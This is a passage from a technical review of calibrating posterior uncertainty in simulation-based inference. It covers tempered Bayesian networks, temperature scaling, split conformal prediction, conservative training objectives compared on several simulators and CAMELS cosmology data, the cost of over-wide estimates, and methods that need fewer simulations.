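At $T = 1$, the variational objective aims at the exact posterior over weights. At any other temperature, it aims at a distribution proportional to

$$p(\phi)\prod_{i=1}^{N} q_\phi(\theta_i \mid x_i)^{1/T}.$$

With $T = 0.01$, each simulation counts as 100 independent simulations with the same result. In the coin example, three heads count as 300, and the predicted probability of another head rises from 80% to 301/302, or 99.7%. As $T$ approaches zero, the prior loses all influence and $Q$ concentrates on the best-fitting weights, as in ordinary training.

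This undermines the purpose of averaging over weights, which is to represent the uncertainty that remains given the actual data. In the earlier example of 83% coverage, a correct Bayesian average would restore coverage to 95% by adding the epistemic standard deviation of 0.71 that the network left out. If each data point were counted 100 times, the epistemic standard deviation would shrink about tenfold, to 0.07, and coverage would return to 83%.

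Delaunoy and colleagues recommend raising the temperature $T$ if the posterior is overconfident and lowering it if the predictions are poor. They cite Wenzel and colleagues, who advocated low temperatures in 2020. Choosing $T$ this way requires checking coverage on held-out simulations, as does choosing the strength of a balancing penalty, and with a budget of ten simulations, none can be spared for this check.

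Another defence of lowering the temperature is that training at $T = 1$ is not exactly Bayesian either. Independent bell curves cannot represent how the weights depend on one another, and the prior over weights only approximates the Gaussian process. If these simplifications make the network too cautious, a lower temperature can bring the posterior closer to the right width. The cosmology test fits this explanation, because its posteriors were conservative even at $T = 0.01$, where an exact calculation would have included very little epistemic uncertainty.

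This defence explains why a lower temperature can help, but not how low it should be. A value of 0.01 worked for the cosmological simulations but caused overconfidence on some of the artificial problems. Delaunoy suggests that replacing the independent bell curves with a more accurate approximation could make Bayesian networks more informative, which would reduce the need to lower $T$, but he did not test this.

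The methods for language models also depart from strict Bayesian reasoning. Lin and colleagues multiply the KL term by 0.2, which amounts to a temperature of 0.2 if the other term sums the log probabilities over each batch, as their algorithm specifies. Laplace-LoRA keeps the prior at full weight but uses the training labels to set its width, although a prior is supposed to describe beliefs held before seeing the labels.

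## Correcting the width with held-out data

Conservative objectives try to prevent overconfidence during training, usually with the same examples that cause it. The main alternative is to set some examples aside, train on the rest in the ordinary way, and then use the held-out examples to correct the width. The network was not fitted to these examples, so its errors on them are, on average, as large as its errors on new data.

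### Temperature scaling

For a classifier, the simplest correction is temperature scaling. Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ changes the network's probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ to

$$p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence. With two categories and $T = 2$, for example, 99% becomes 91%. One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out examples. Because there is only one number to fit, this takes far fewer examples than training the network, as Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) explain in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*.

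A temperature fitted to very few examples can still be inaccurate. The earlier network classifies 80% of new examples correctly and its scores all have the same absolute value, so temperature scaling sets its confidence equal to its accuracy on the held-out examples. That accuracy typically differs from 80% by four percentage points with 100 held-out examples, and by 13 points with ten. With ten, the network also has an 11% chance of classifying them all correctly, in which case temperature scaling gives every prediction a confidence of 100%, as unrestricted training would.

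### Split conformal prediction

For credible regions, one can adjust the level instead, as Delaunoy describes. In the earlier example, the model's 95% interval covered the truth only 83% of the time, but its 99.5% interval would have covered it 95% of the time. Finding the right level requires measuring coverage on held-out examples, and the measurement is uncertain when there are few of them.

Split conformal prediction allows for this uncertainty. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that works with any model:

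1. Train the model on one part of the data and hold out the other $n$ examples.
2. Choose a score $s(x, \theta)$ that is high when $\theta$ fits the model's prediction for $x$ badly. For a single predicted value, this can be the absolute error. For a posterior, it can be minus the density, $-q(\theta \mid x)$.
3. Compute the score of each held-out example and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
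4. For a target coverage of $\gamma$, calculate $(n+1)\gamma$ and round it up to a whole number $k$. The $k$-th lowest score is the threshold.
5. For a new observation, return every $\theta$ whose score is at most the threshold.

If no two scores are equal, the region's coverage satisfies

$$\gamma \;\le\; P(\theta \in \text{region}) \;\le\; \gamma + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The proof assumes only that the held-out examples and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so it is one of the $k$ lowest with probability $k/(n+1)$. With 20 held-out examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 19th lowest score and the coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. Using the 18th, which is the 90th percentile of the held-out scores, would give only 18/21, or 86%.

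Of the methods Delaunoy discusses in his thesis, only conformal prediction has a guarantee for a finite number of examples, and that guarantee holds however bad the model is.

### What scarcity does to the guarantee

The guaranteed coverage is an average over the held-out sets one might have drawn. One actually draws a single set and keeps its threshold, which may be too low or too high. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the resulting coverage, based on a result in Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). For continuous scores, the coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. The table applies this distribution to a target of 90%.

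| Held-out examples | Threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 100% (unbounded region) | – | – |
| 9 | Highest score | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 20 | 19th lowest | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 18% |
| 100 | 91st lowest | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901st lowest | 90.0% | 0.9 points | Under 0.001% |

With eight examples, the procedure requires the ninth lowest score, which does not exist. The region must then include every possible value, so it is unbounded unless the prior limits the parameters. A 95% target requires at least 19 held-out examples, and a 99% target at least 99.

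Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 held-out examples sufficient for most purposes. With fewer, coverage is still correct on average, but an unlucky held-out set can lead to poor coverage. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail of the coverage distribution determines how often this happens.

Park and colleagues control this tail by choosing a higher threshold. They allow at most $m$ held-out examples to fall outside their regions, where $m$ is the largest number that satisfies

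$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}(1-\gamma)^i\gamma^{\,n-i} < \delta.$$

The coverage is then at least $\gamma$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 90% coverage with 95% probability, this requires at least 29 held-out examples, and with only 29, all of them must lie inside their regions. With 100 examples, up to four may lie outside, compared with nine under the ordinary procedure.

### The cost of holding examples out

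Held-out examples can't be used for training. In the earlier regression with 10 coefficients and 20 examples, a 90% interval would require holding out at least nine. Holding out nine would leave 11 for training, and the average variance of the prediction error would then be infinite.

With 40 examples, the correction is possible, but holding out data makes the intervals considerably wider. The table gives the average half-width of a 90% interval, in units of the noise's standard deviation. For simplicity, the calculation treats prediction errors as normally distributed with their average variance. The top row shows an ideal case in which the size of the errors is known without holding out any data.

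| Held out | Used for training | Standard deviation of prediction error | Distance to either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.16 | 1.91 |
| 9 | 31 | 1.22 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.45 | 2.56 |

Holding out nine examples gives shorter intervals than holding out 20, but the coverage depends more on which examples they are.

Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, derive how the split between training and held-out data that gives the shortest intervals changes as the dataset grows. For linear regression, the two parts should grow in proportion, and in their simulations with five inputs, roughly equal halves worked best. More flexible models learn more slowly and need a larger share for training. For kernel regression, which predicts by averaging nearby examples, the training part should grow as the held-out part to the power $1 + d/4$,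 where $d$ is the number of inputs. With five inputs, doubling the held-out part requires almost five times as much training data.

These results describe growth rates, so they don't give the best split for a particular small dataset. Das and colleagues also propose finding the split by experiment on perhaps five or ten separate subsets of the data, but a small dataset doesn't have enough data to divide this way. Full conformal prediction needs no split, but it requires retraining the model for every candidate output.

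### Correct coverage from a poor estimate

Conformal prediction changes only the threshold, so it can't improve a poor estimate. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a classifier whose scores are random noise. Its prediction sets are random collections of categories, large enough to contain the correct one as often as required. The method also returns a region for one chosen coverage level and leaves the posterior unchanged.

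Applying a single density threshold to all observations can make coverage uneven even when the posterior is exact. Suppose the exact posterior is normal, with standard deviation 1 for half of all observations and 10 for the other half. 90% regions computed separately for each observation would contain the true value 90% of the time in both halves. But the narrow posteriors have ten times the peak density of the wide ones, so a common threshold with 90% coverage overall would cover the true value 99% of the time for the narrow posteriors and only 81% for the wide ones.

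No correction can remove this problem entirely. Vovk proves that if a method guarantees 90% coverage at every value of a continuous input, whatever the distribution of the data, its prediction regions must be infinitely large at least 90% of the time. Practical methods therefore aim for approximately correct coverage within groups of similar observations.

### Calibrating credible regions locally

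Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *CP4SBI*, developed two such methods for simulation-based inference. One uses a regression tree to divide the observations into groups with similar scores and computes a separate threshold for each group.

The other method, the CDF variant, draws 1,000 parameter values from the estimated posterior for each held-out observation and computes the share of draws whose density is at least as high as that of the true parameter. This share is the lowest credible level whose region contains the true parameter, and the method uses it as the conformal score. If the threshold is 0.96, every observation gets its 96% credible region. The method therefore adjusts the credible level as Delaunoy describes, but with the finite-sample correction. In the example with narrow and wide curves, it would give close to 90% coverage for both.

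The researchers tested both methods on ten standard problems with a target coverage of 90%, using four fifths of the simulations for training and one fifth for calibration. They measured coverage separately for individual observations, using draws from the exact posterior, and averaged its distance from 90%. The last two columns show the number of problems on which each method, applied to neural posterior estimation (NPE), was among the best by this measure.

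| Total simulations | Held out | Smallest group allowed in the tree | Tree variant | CDF variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 400 | 75 | Similar to a single threshold | 9 of 10 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 300 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The tree works poorly with small simulation budgets because it divides the held-out set further. With 400 examples, it can form at most five groups of 75. In a group that small, coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points. The CDF variant uses all 400 examples to set one threshold, so it is the better choice when simulations are scarce.

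With 10,000 simulations, the corrections widened some regions and narrowed others. On a problem with a mixture of two bell curves, both methods increased the average area of the 90% region from 8.1 to 9.9. On Two Moons, where the ordinary regions were too large, the tree reduced the average area from 0.069 to 0.051 and the CDF variant reduced it to 0.060. Doubling the number of simulations reduced the tree's average area on Two Moons to 0.038. Cabezas and colleagues acknowledge that a poor posterior leads to wide regions even after calibration.

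The evidence is limited because, for most of the problems, the researchers had exact posterior draws for only ten observations. They also used the whole held-out set both to build the tree and to compute its thresholds, so the formal guarantee does not strictly apply to the tree variant as tested.

### Learning the uncertainty on a separate split

Held-out examples can also set the width during training. Brito (2026), in *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates*, does this for surrogates, which are networks that imitate slow solvers of differential equations. The network has two variances, $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$. In the simplest version, the losses for a prediction error $r$ are, apart from constants,

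$$\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma_p^2 + \frac{r^2+\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_p^2}\right] \text{ in training}, \qquad \tfrac12\left[\log(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_g^2) + \frac{r^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_g^2}\right] \text{ on held-out data}.$$

Training steps adjust the network's weights and $\sigma_p^2$. After every fifth one, an extra step adjusts only $\sigma_g^2$, using the held-out loss.

In the regression with 20 training examples and a noise variance of 1, the average squared error was 0.5 on the training data and 2.11 on new data. Training steps bring $\sigma_p^2$ to $0.5 + \sigma_g^2$, while held-out steps bring the total variance to 2.11. Both conditions hold when $\sigma_g^2$ is about 0.8 and $\sigma_p^2$ is about 1.3. With 200 training examples, the errors were 0.95 and 1.05, so $\sigma_g^2$ falls to 0.05.

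Brito observed the same trend in surrogates. The uncertainty learned from held-out data rose when the training set shrank and when the network received a smaller part of each field it had to predict. The table compares this method's average gap between stated and actual coverage on test data with the gaps for Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of three networks.

| Training-set size | Learned on held-out data | Dropout | Ensemble |
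|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7% | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| 40 | 1.4% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| 70 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The new method had the smallest gap at every size, although the gap was still large with 20 examples. Dropout had a lower log loss than the new method at the three smallest sizes, and the ensemble had a lower one at the largest. Each figure for the new method comes from a single run.

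In another experiment, on air pressure over the surface of cars, Brito used 30 examples for training and 50 for learning the uncertainty. The uncertainty was high where the errors were large. But someone with 80 examples could instead train on most of them, and Brito does not report whether that would give better predictions. Unlike conformal prediction, the method also has no coverage guarantee.

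### Combining correction with conservative training

Conformal prediction works with any model, so it can be applied after training with any conservative objective. Whether the combination helps depends on how the objective changes the predictions. Suppose conservative training doubles every standard deviation and leaves the centres unchanged. If the score is the error divided by the reported standard deviation, every held-out score halves, the threshold halves, and the conformal intervals are the same as they would have been without conservative training.

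Conservative training therefore improves the corrected regions only if it moves the centres closer to the truth or makes the widths better reflect the difficulty of each observation. Bayesian networks and ensembles can improve the widths by increasing them most where the data are consistent with many answers. Label smoothing can make the widths reflect difficulty less well, because it makes easy and hard examples harder to tell apart. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using a Bayesian model's predictive density as the score. Under certain technical assumptions, including that the model is correct, this gives the smallest average regions of any method with the required coverage.

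The final correction needs examples that were not used for training or tuning. Park and colleagues use separate sets to train the network, choose the temperature and set the threshold. Laplante and colleagues train against the worst dataset within a chosen radius. After choosing the radius, they retrain on all the simulations, so a conformal correction would require additional ones.

With fewer than nine held-out examples, a conformal correction cannot give a useful 90% region, so the width has to come from conservative training alone. With a few dozen, one cautious option is to let the correction widen the conservatively trained model's regions but never narrow them, so that an unlucky held-out set cannot shrink them. The guaranteed minimum coverage still holds.

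## What wider estimates cost

A correction that can widen regions but never narrow them protects coverage, but it leaves some regions wider than they need to be. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how people use the posterior and how large the error in its width would be without the correction.

### The argument from unequal harm

Hermans and colleagues argue that a posterior estimate should err on the wide side at every simulation budget, because no estimate matches the exact posterior and being too wide is the less harmful error. The physical sciences, they say, progress by excluding parameter values at a stated level of confidence, as physicists did for the mass of the Higgs boson. Wrongly excluding the true value can send research in the wrong direction, while failing to exclude a false value is, in their words, "much less detrimental".

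Although the estimates are inexact, the error may be so small when simulations are plentiful that deliberately widening the estimates loses more in precision than it gains in protection against overconfidence. Widening is also a poor remedy for a badly misplaced posterior. If the true value lies five reported standard deviations from the centre, doubling the width extends the 95% interval to only 3.9 of the original standard deviations, so it still excludes the true value.

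The view of science as exclusion fits particle physics and cosmology well, but scientists also use posteriors to make predictions, compare models and choose the next experiment. An overly wide posterior makes all of these harder. It also excludes fewer parameter values. A posterior's width is often inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so an interval twice as wide as necessary excludes no more than one from an exact posterior based on a quarter of the observations.

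Delaunoy suggests treating a model's exclusion as provisional when it is based on an approximate calculation. Scientists would call the model improbable instead of refuted, and return to it if they found fault with the approximation. This would make wrong exclusions less harmful and so weaken the case for wide estimates. However, an overconfident posterior gives scientists no reason to look again.

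### The price of a wrong width

Log loss gives one measure of how unequal the harm is. Suppose the exact posterior is a bell curve, and a model reports the right centre but multiplies the standard deviation by $r$. Its expected log loss exceeds the minimum by

$$\log r + \frac{1}{2r^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The table gives this excess in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.

| Factor by which the width is wrong | Too wide | Too narrow |
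|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 47.2 |

When the width is slightly wrong, a posterior that is too narrow has almost the same excess loss as one that is too wide. When the width is wrong by a large factor, the narrow posterior is far worse, because its excess loss grows with the square of that factor, while the wide posterior's grows only with the logarithm. The argument for caution is therefore strongest where the width could be badly wrong, as it can be with few simulations. If a model reports half the correct width, a correction that overshoots to twice the correct width would still reduce the loss by 0.49 nats.

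Log loss also gives a measure of how much caution is reasonable. If the correct variance is uncertain, the expected loss is lowest when the model reports the average of the possible variances. For example, if the correct standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the best single value to report is $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$, slightly above the midpoint. Making sure that the posterior is never too narrow would require reporting at least 2, which is much more cautious.

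The loss from excess width also grows with the number of parameters. With five independent parameters, doubling every standard deviation lowers the expected log density by 1.6 nats and makes a credible region 32 times as large.

### When a vague answer is costly

The same errors can have different costs when a forecast is used to make a decision. Suppose a town has to choose the height of a flood wall, and the peak water level follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Each metre of wall above the peak wastes 1 unit of money, and each metre of water above the wall does 9 units of damage. To minimise the expected cost under its forecast, the town builds the wall to the forecast's 90th percentile.

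The wall is 1.28 metres too high if the forecast standard deviation is twice the correct value, and 0.64 metres too low if it is half. The table gives the resulting increase in expected cost, along with the same calculation for damage of 99 units per metre.

| Damage per metre of flooding | Forecast twice too wide | Forecast half as wide as it should be |
|---|---|---|
| 9 units | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 99 units | 1.99 | 4.54 |

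When flooding causes 9 units of damage, the vague forecast leads to a greater loss than the overconfident one, even though flooding does nine times as much damage as unnecessary height. Overconfidence is the worse error only when flooding does even more damage than that. The town cannot postpone its decision, whereas a scientist who fails to rule out a false value can usually wait for more data. Hermans and colleagues' claim about harm is therefore reasonable for open-ended research, but it doesn't apply to every decision.

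### Failures that average coverage hides

Someone who accepts the argument still needs to know whether a given estimate is cautious. Expected coverage is an imperfect guide because it is an average, and a good average can hide poor coverage for some observations. For example, a model's 95% regions might contain the truth 99% of the time for half of all observations and 92% of the time for the rest. Its average coverage would be 95.5%, so it would pass the test even though it is overconfident for half of the observations.

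Testing the halves separately would reveal the problem if someone knew how to divide the observations. Even then, distinguishing 92% from 95% with reasonable confidence would take over 300 test cases from the second half. Delaunoy notes that most methods for guaranteeing coverage at particular observations train another model, which adds another approximation.

He also points out that coverage depends on how one writes the parameters, because stretching or compressing a parameter's scale changes which values have the highest density. In his example, $\theta$ follows a standard bell curve, and its 95% region runs from about −1.95 to 1.95. The 95% region of $e^\theta$ runs from 0.03 to 5.23, which corresponds to $\theta$ from about −3.5 to 1.65.

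A change of scale can therefore turn a conservative estimate into an overconfident one. Suppose the exact posterior for $\theta$ has standard deviation 1 and the model's estimate has standard deviation 1.43. The estimate's 25% region contains the truth 35% of the time. If the scientist works with $e^\theta$ instead, the model's 25% region contains the truth only 18% of the time. Delaunoy recommends using expert knowledge to choose a scale on which a flat distribution represents what experts consider uncertainty.

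### Four training objectives on four simulators

Comparing conservative objectives with ordinary neural posterior estimation (NPE) shows how much informativeness each one gives up. Laplante and colleagues made this comparison for three conservative versions of NPE: balancing, the coverage penalty of Falkiewicz and colleagues, and DRO-NPE, Laplante and colleagues' own worst-case training method. They trained every method with five random seeds at each of five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 simulations. All methods used the same normalising flow and 1,000 passes over the data.

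Three of the simulators were Lotka–Volterra, Two Moons and the random-points problem, this time with all five of its parameters unknown. The fourth was a robot arm, where the task is to infer the arm's starting height and three joint angles from the position of its tip. The researchers measured coverage on 500 new pairs.

| Training | Random points | Lotka–Volterra | Two Moons | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
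| Ordinary | Overconfident | Overconfident | Nearly calibrated on average | Nearly calibrated on average |
| Balanced | Mostly conservative | Overconfident at small budgets | Conservative, too wide at large budgets | Overconfident at small budgets, too wide at large ones |
| Coverage penalty | Not reliably conservative | Mostly conservative | Conservative | Conservative, but unstable |
| Worst case | Conservative | Slightly overconfident with 1,024 simulations | Nearly calibrated | Nearly calibrated |

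Estimates from ordinary training became less overconfident on the random points and Lotka–Volterra as the budget grew, but they remained somewhat overconfident. On the other two simulators, average coverage was good, although individual runs sometimes differed substantially. Worst-case training had about the same average coverage on those two simulators and varied less between runs, which matters to someone who trains only one network.

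Balancing did worst with few simulations, which is when it was most needed. On two simulators it left the posterior overconfident in that setting, and on two it made the posterior too wide when there were many simulations. Laplante and colleagues suggest that it fails with few simulations because the balancing penalty for NPE treats the network's density as the exact posterior, which is a poor approximation early in training.

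The coverage penalty produced cautious estimates more consistently but was harder to train with. At larger simulation budgets, its loss sometimes stopped being a valid number, and the researchers then kept the network from the last stable pass. Some results are missing, including those for the robot arm with 16,384 simulations.

Balancing and the coverage penalty often made estimates more cautious but increased log loss. Worst-case training had the lowest log loss overall, often lower than that of ordinary training. Wider estimates are therefore not always less informative, as some of Falkiewicz and colleagues' experiments also showed.

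### The test on cosmological simulations

Laplante and colleagues then applied the four methods to CAMELS, a collection of simulated universes that model gas and galaxies as well as dark matter. They trained on 900 detailed simulations and tested on 100. The task was again to infer the density of matter and $\sigma_8$, this time from a summary of 39 numbers. Exploding stars and black holes also affect the distribution of matter, so different combinations of causes can produce similar data.

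Ordinary training produced severely overconfident posteriors and a much worse log loss than any conservative method. Balancing improved the log loss but left the posteriors strongly overconfident. The coverage penalty did better on both measures, but its coverage was still too low at every level. Worst-case training had the lowest log loss and the coverage closest to the stated levels.

With only 100 test cases, the standard error of the measured coverage is about two percentage points at the 95% level and five at the 50% level. The five training runs do not reduce this error, because they all used the same test cases. The ranking of the four methods is more reliable than the coverage measured for each, because an unusually difficult test set is difficult for all of them.

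### How fair the comparison was

Laplante and colleagues ran the comparison and also developed one of the four methods, worst-case training, and some of their choices favoured it. They tuned its radius for every simulator and budget, but used the recommended default strengths for the other two penalties. They also changed the flow's activation function to suit their theory. They acknowledge that the coverage penalty was less stable in their setting than in its original implementation, possibly because of the different flow.

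Their appendix reports whether tuning helped the competing methods in two cases where coverage was poor. For balancing on the random points with 1,024 simulations, tuning raised the average strength from 100 to 415 and substantially improved the log loss, but the posteriors remained overconfident. For the coverage penalty on Lotka–Volterra with the same budget, tuning left the coverage unchanged and slightly worsened the log loss. Default settings therefore explain part of balancing's poor log loss, but not the poor coverage of either method in these tests.

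The main runs also did not use early stopping. In the Lotka–Volterra test described earlier, early stopping helped ordinary training most and improved the log loss of every method except the coverage penalty. A flow with three layers and 32 units per hidden layer also tended to have better coverage and a lower log loss than one with twelve layers and 512 units. Someone with few simulations can get some of the benefit of a conservative objective by stopping early and using a smaller network, without extra computation.

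The appendix prints both rival penalties incorrectly. The balancing penalty is missing its square, and the coverage penalty applies to ranks that are too high instead of too low. Training with the reversed coverage penalty would tend to make a network overconfident, but the reported results for that penalty are mostly conservative, which suggests a misprint rather than an error in the experiments.

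Results can also change with the network and training procedure. Balanced NPE was conservative on Two Moons in this comparison but overconfident in the 2023 study that introduced it. An independent comparison with early stopping and tuned penalties for all methods would be more conclusive than either study.

### Computation, and whether the caution fades

The methods also differ in how much computation they take to train and use, and in whether their estimates become exact as the number of simulations grows. The table includes the ensembles and Bayesian networks from earlier sections, which were not part of this comparison.

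| Method | Training, compared with one ordinary network | Network evaluations per prediction | What happens with more simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Slightly more | 1 | The exact posterior remains the target, but some posteriors stay too wide |
| Coverage penalty | About twice as long on a GPU | 1 | The exact posterior remains the target, but noisy ranks can keep posteriors too wide |
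| Worst case | 1.25 times as long on a GPU, or 16 to 21 times with the search for a radius | 1 | The caution fades if the radius shrinks |
| Ensemble of five | Five times as long | 5 | The members usually come to agree |
| Bayesian network | Similar, plus fitting the prior | 100 | The prior's influence fades slowly |

Extra computation during training is easy to accept when simulations are slow, because training happens once and a single run of a detailed simulator can take hundreds of hours. Computation for prediction is repeated for every observation, so a survey of 10,000 galaxies would need a million network evaluations with the Bayesian approach and 10,000 with any of the three penalties.

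The largest drawback of the Bayesian network at full strength is that it may need more simulations to match ordinary NPE's log density. This is a serious problem for someone who chose a conservative method because simulations were scarce. But there may be no good alternative at the smallest simulation budgets, because balancing is unreliable with so few simulations.

Ensembles are simple, but they can overcorrect for overconfidence. In *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology*, Saoulis, Piras and colleagues (2025) found that averaging five networks made their posteriors too wide. They expected larger ensembles to fix this, but thought training them would take too much computation.

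### Getting more from the same simulations

Widening a posterior corrects its stated uncertainty without improving its centre. In the earlier example of 83% coverage, where scarce data had shifted the network's centre, reporting the right width would reduce the log loss from 1.58 to 1.42 nats, but the exact posterior would reach 1.06. Widening therefore recovers 0.16 of the 0.52 nats lost, and recovering the rest requires a better estimate of the centre. Several methods try to improve that estimate without more runs of the expensive simulator.

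One of them uses Bayes' rule as an additional check during training. Rearranging the rule gives

$$p(x) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)}{p(\theta \mid x)},$$

and the left side does not depend on $\theta$. If a network's posterior is correct, the right side must therefore have the same value for every $\theta$, and a self-consistency loss penalises differences. If the network reports half the correct standard deviation, for example, the formula gives half the correct $p(x)$ at the centre and about 200 times the correct value two standard deviations away. The check can reveal overconfidence without knowing the true parameters, and it also catches a network that merely returns the prior.

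*Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) reports better posteriors with this loss, most clearly when data were scarce. The extra computation happens only during training. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) extends the idea to real observations. It combines the loss with the ordinary NPE loss because training with the self-consistency loss alone was unstable, though in theory that would be sufficient. The self-consistency loss also requires the likelihood. If a second network has to learn the likelihood from the same few simulations, the two networks can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

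A simulator that needs less computation is another source of information. Saoulis and colleagues also worked with CAMELS, but inferred the parameters directly from maps of dark matter. They first trained a network on about 13,000 maps from simulations that include only gravity, then fine-tuned it on maps from the detailed simulations. With pretraining, 800 detailed maps were enough for acceptable calibration, compared with 6,400 without it. On a harder problem with five parameters, pretraining reduced the number of detailed maps needed by a factor of 10 to 15.

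With 200 to 400 detailed maps, the fine-tuned networks were still biased and overconfident. Yet with only 200, they already gave the true parameters a higher density than networks trained from scratch on 6,400. The simpler simulations used for pretraining determine the parameters more precisely than the detailed ones do, so pretraining can leave a network too certain. Saoulis and colleagues suggest that the network needs about 800 maps to adjust its uncertainty.

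*Multifidelity Simulation-based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators* (2025) combines the same kind of pretraining with a procedure for choosing which computationally intensive simulations to run next. This can further reduce the number of simulations needed, but coverage is hardest to test for sequential methods like this one.

*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues, 2025) skips training on the simulator by using TabPFN, a network that other researchers had trained on large numbers of artificial data tables. TabPFN takes the simulations and the observation as input and predicts the parameters one at a time, each given the ones before it. With only 100 simulations, its posteriors were much closer to the exact ones than those of ordinary NPE on most test problems.

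On a model of a single neuron, a version of the TabPFN method that chose its simulations in rounds matched the predictions of a comparable NPE method while using about a tenth as many simulations. The version without rounds was well calibrated on this model with 1,000 and 100,000 simulations but slightly overconfident with 10,000. TabPFN is slower than ordinary NPE at prediction, and it can make good use of only about 10,000 simulations at a time. When there are more, Vetter and colleagues keep those closest to the observation.

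Laplante and colleagues object that methods for reducing the number of simulations needed do not directly make uncertainty estimates reliable, and the remaining overconfidence in these experiments supports their objection. But these methods can be combined with conservative objectives. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses TabPFN only to summarise the data, then trains an ordinary network to estimate the posterior from the summary. In principle, that network could use any of the conservative objectives. Saoulis and colleagues propose balancing during fine-tuning, where their networks were most overconfident, but they have not yet tested it.
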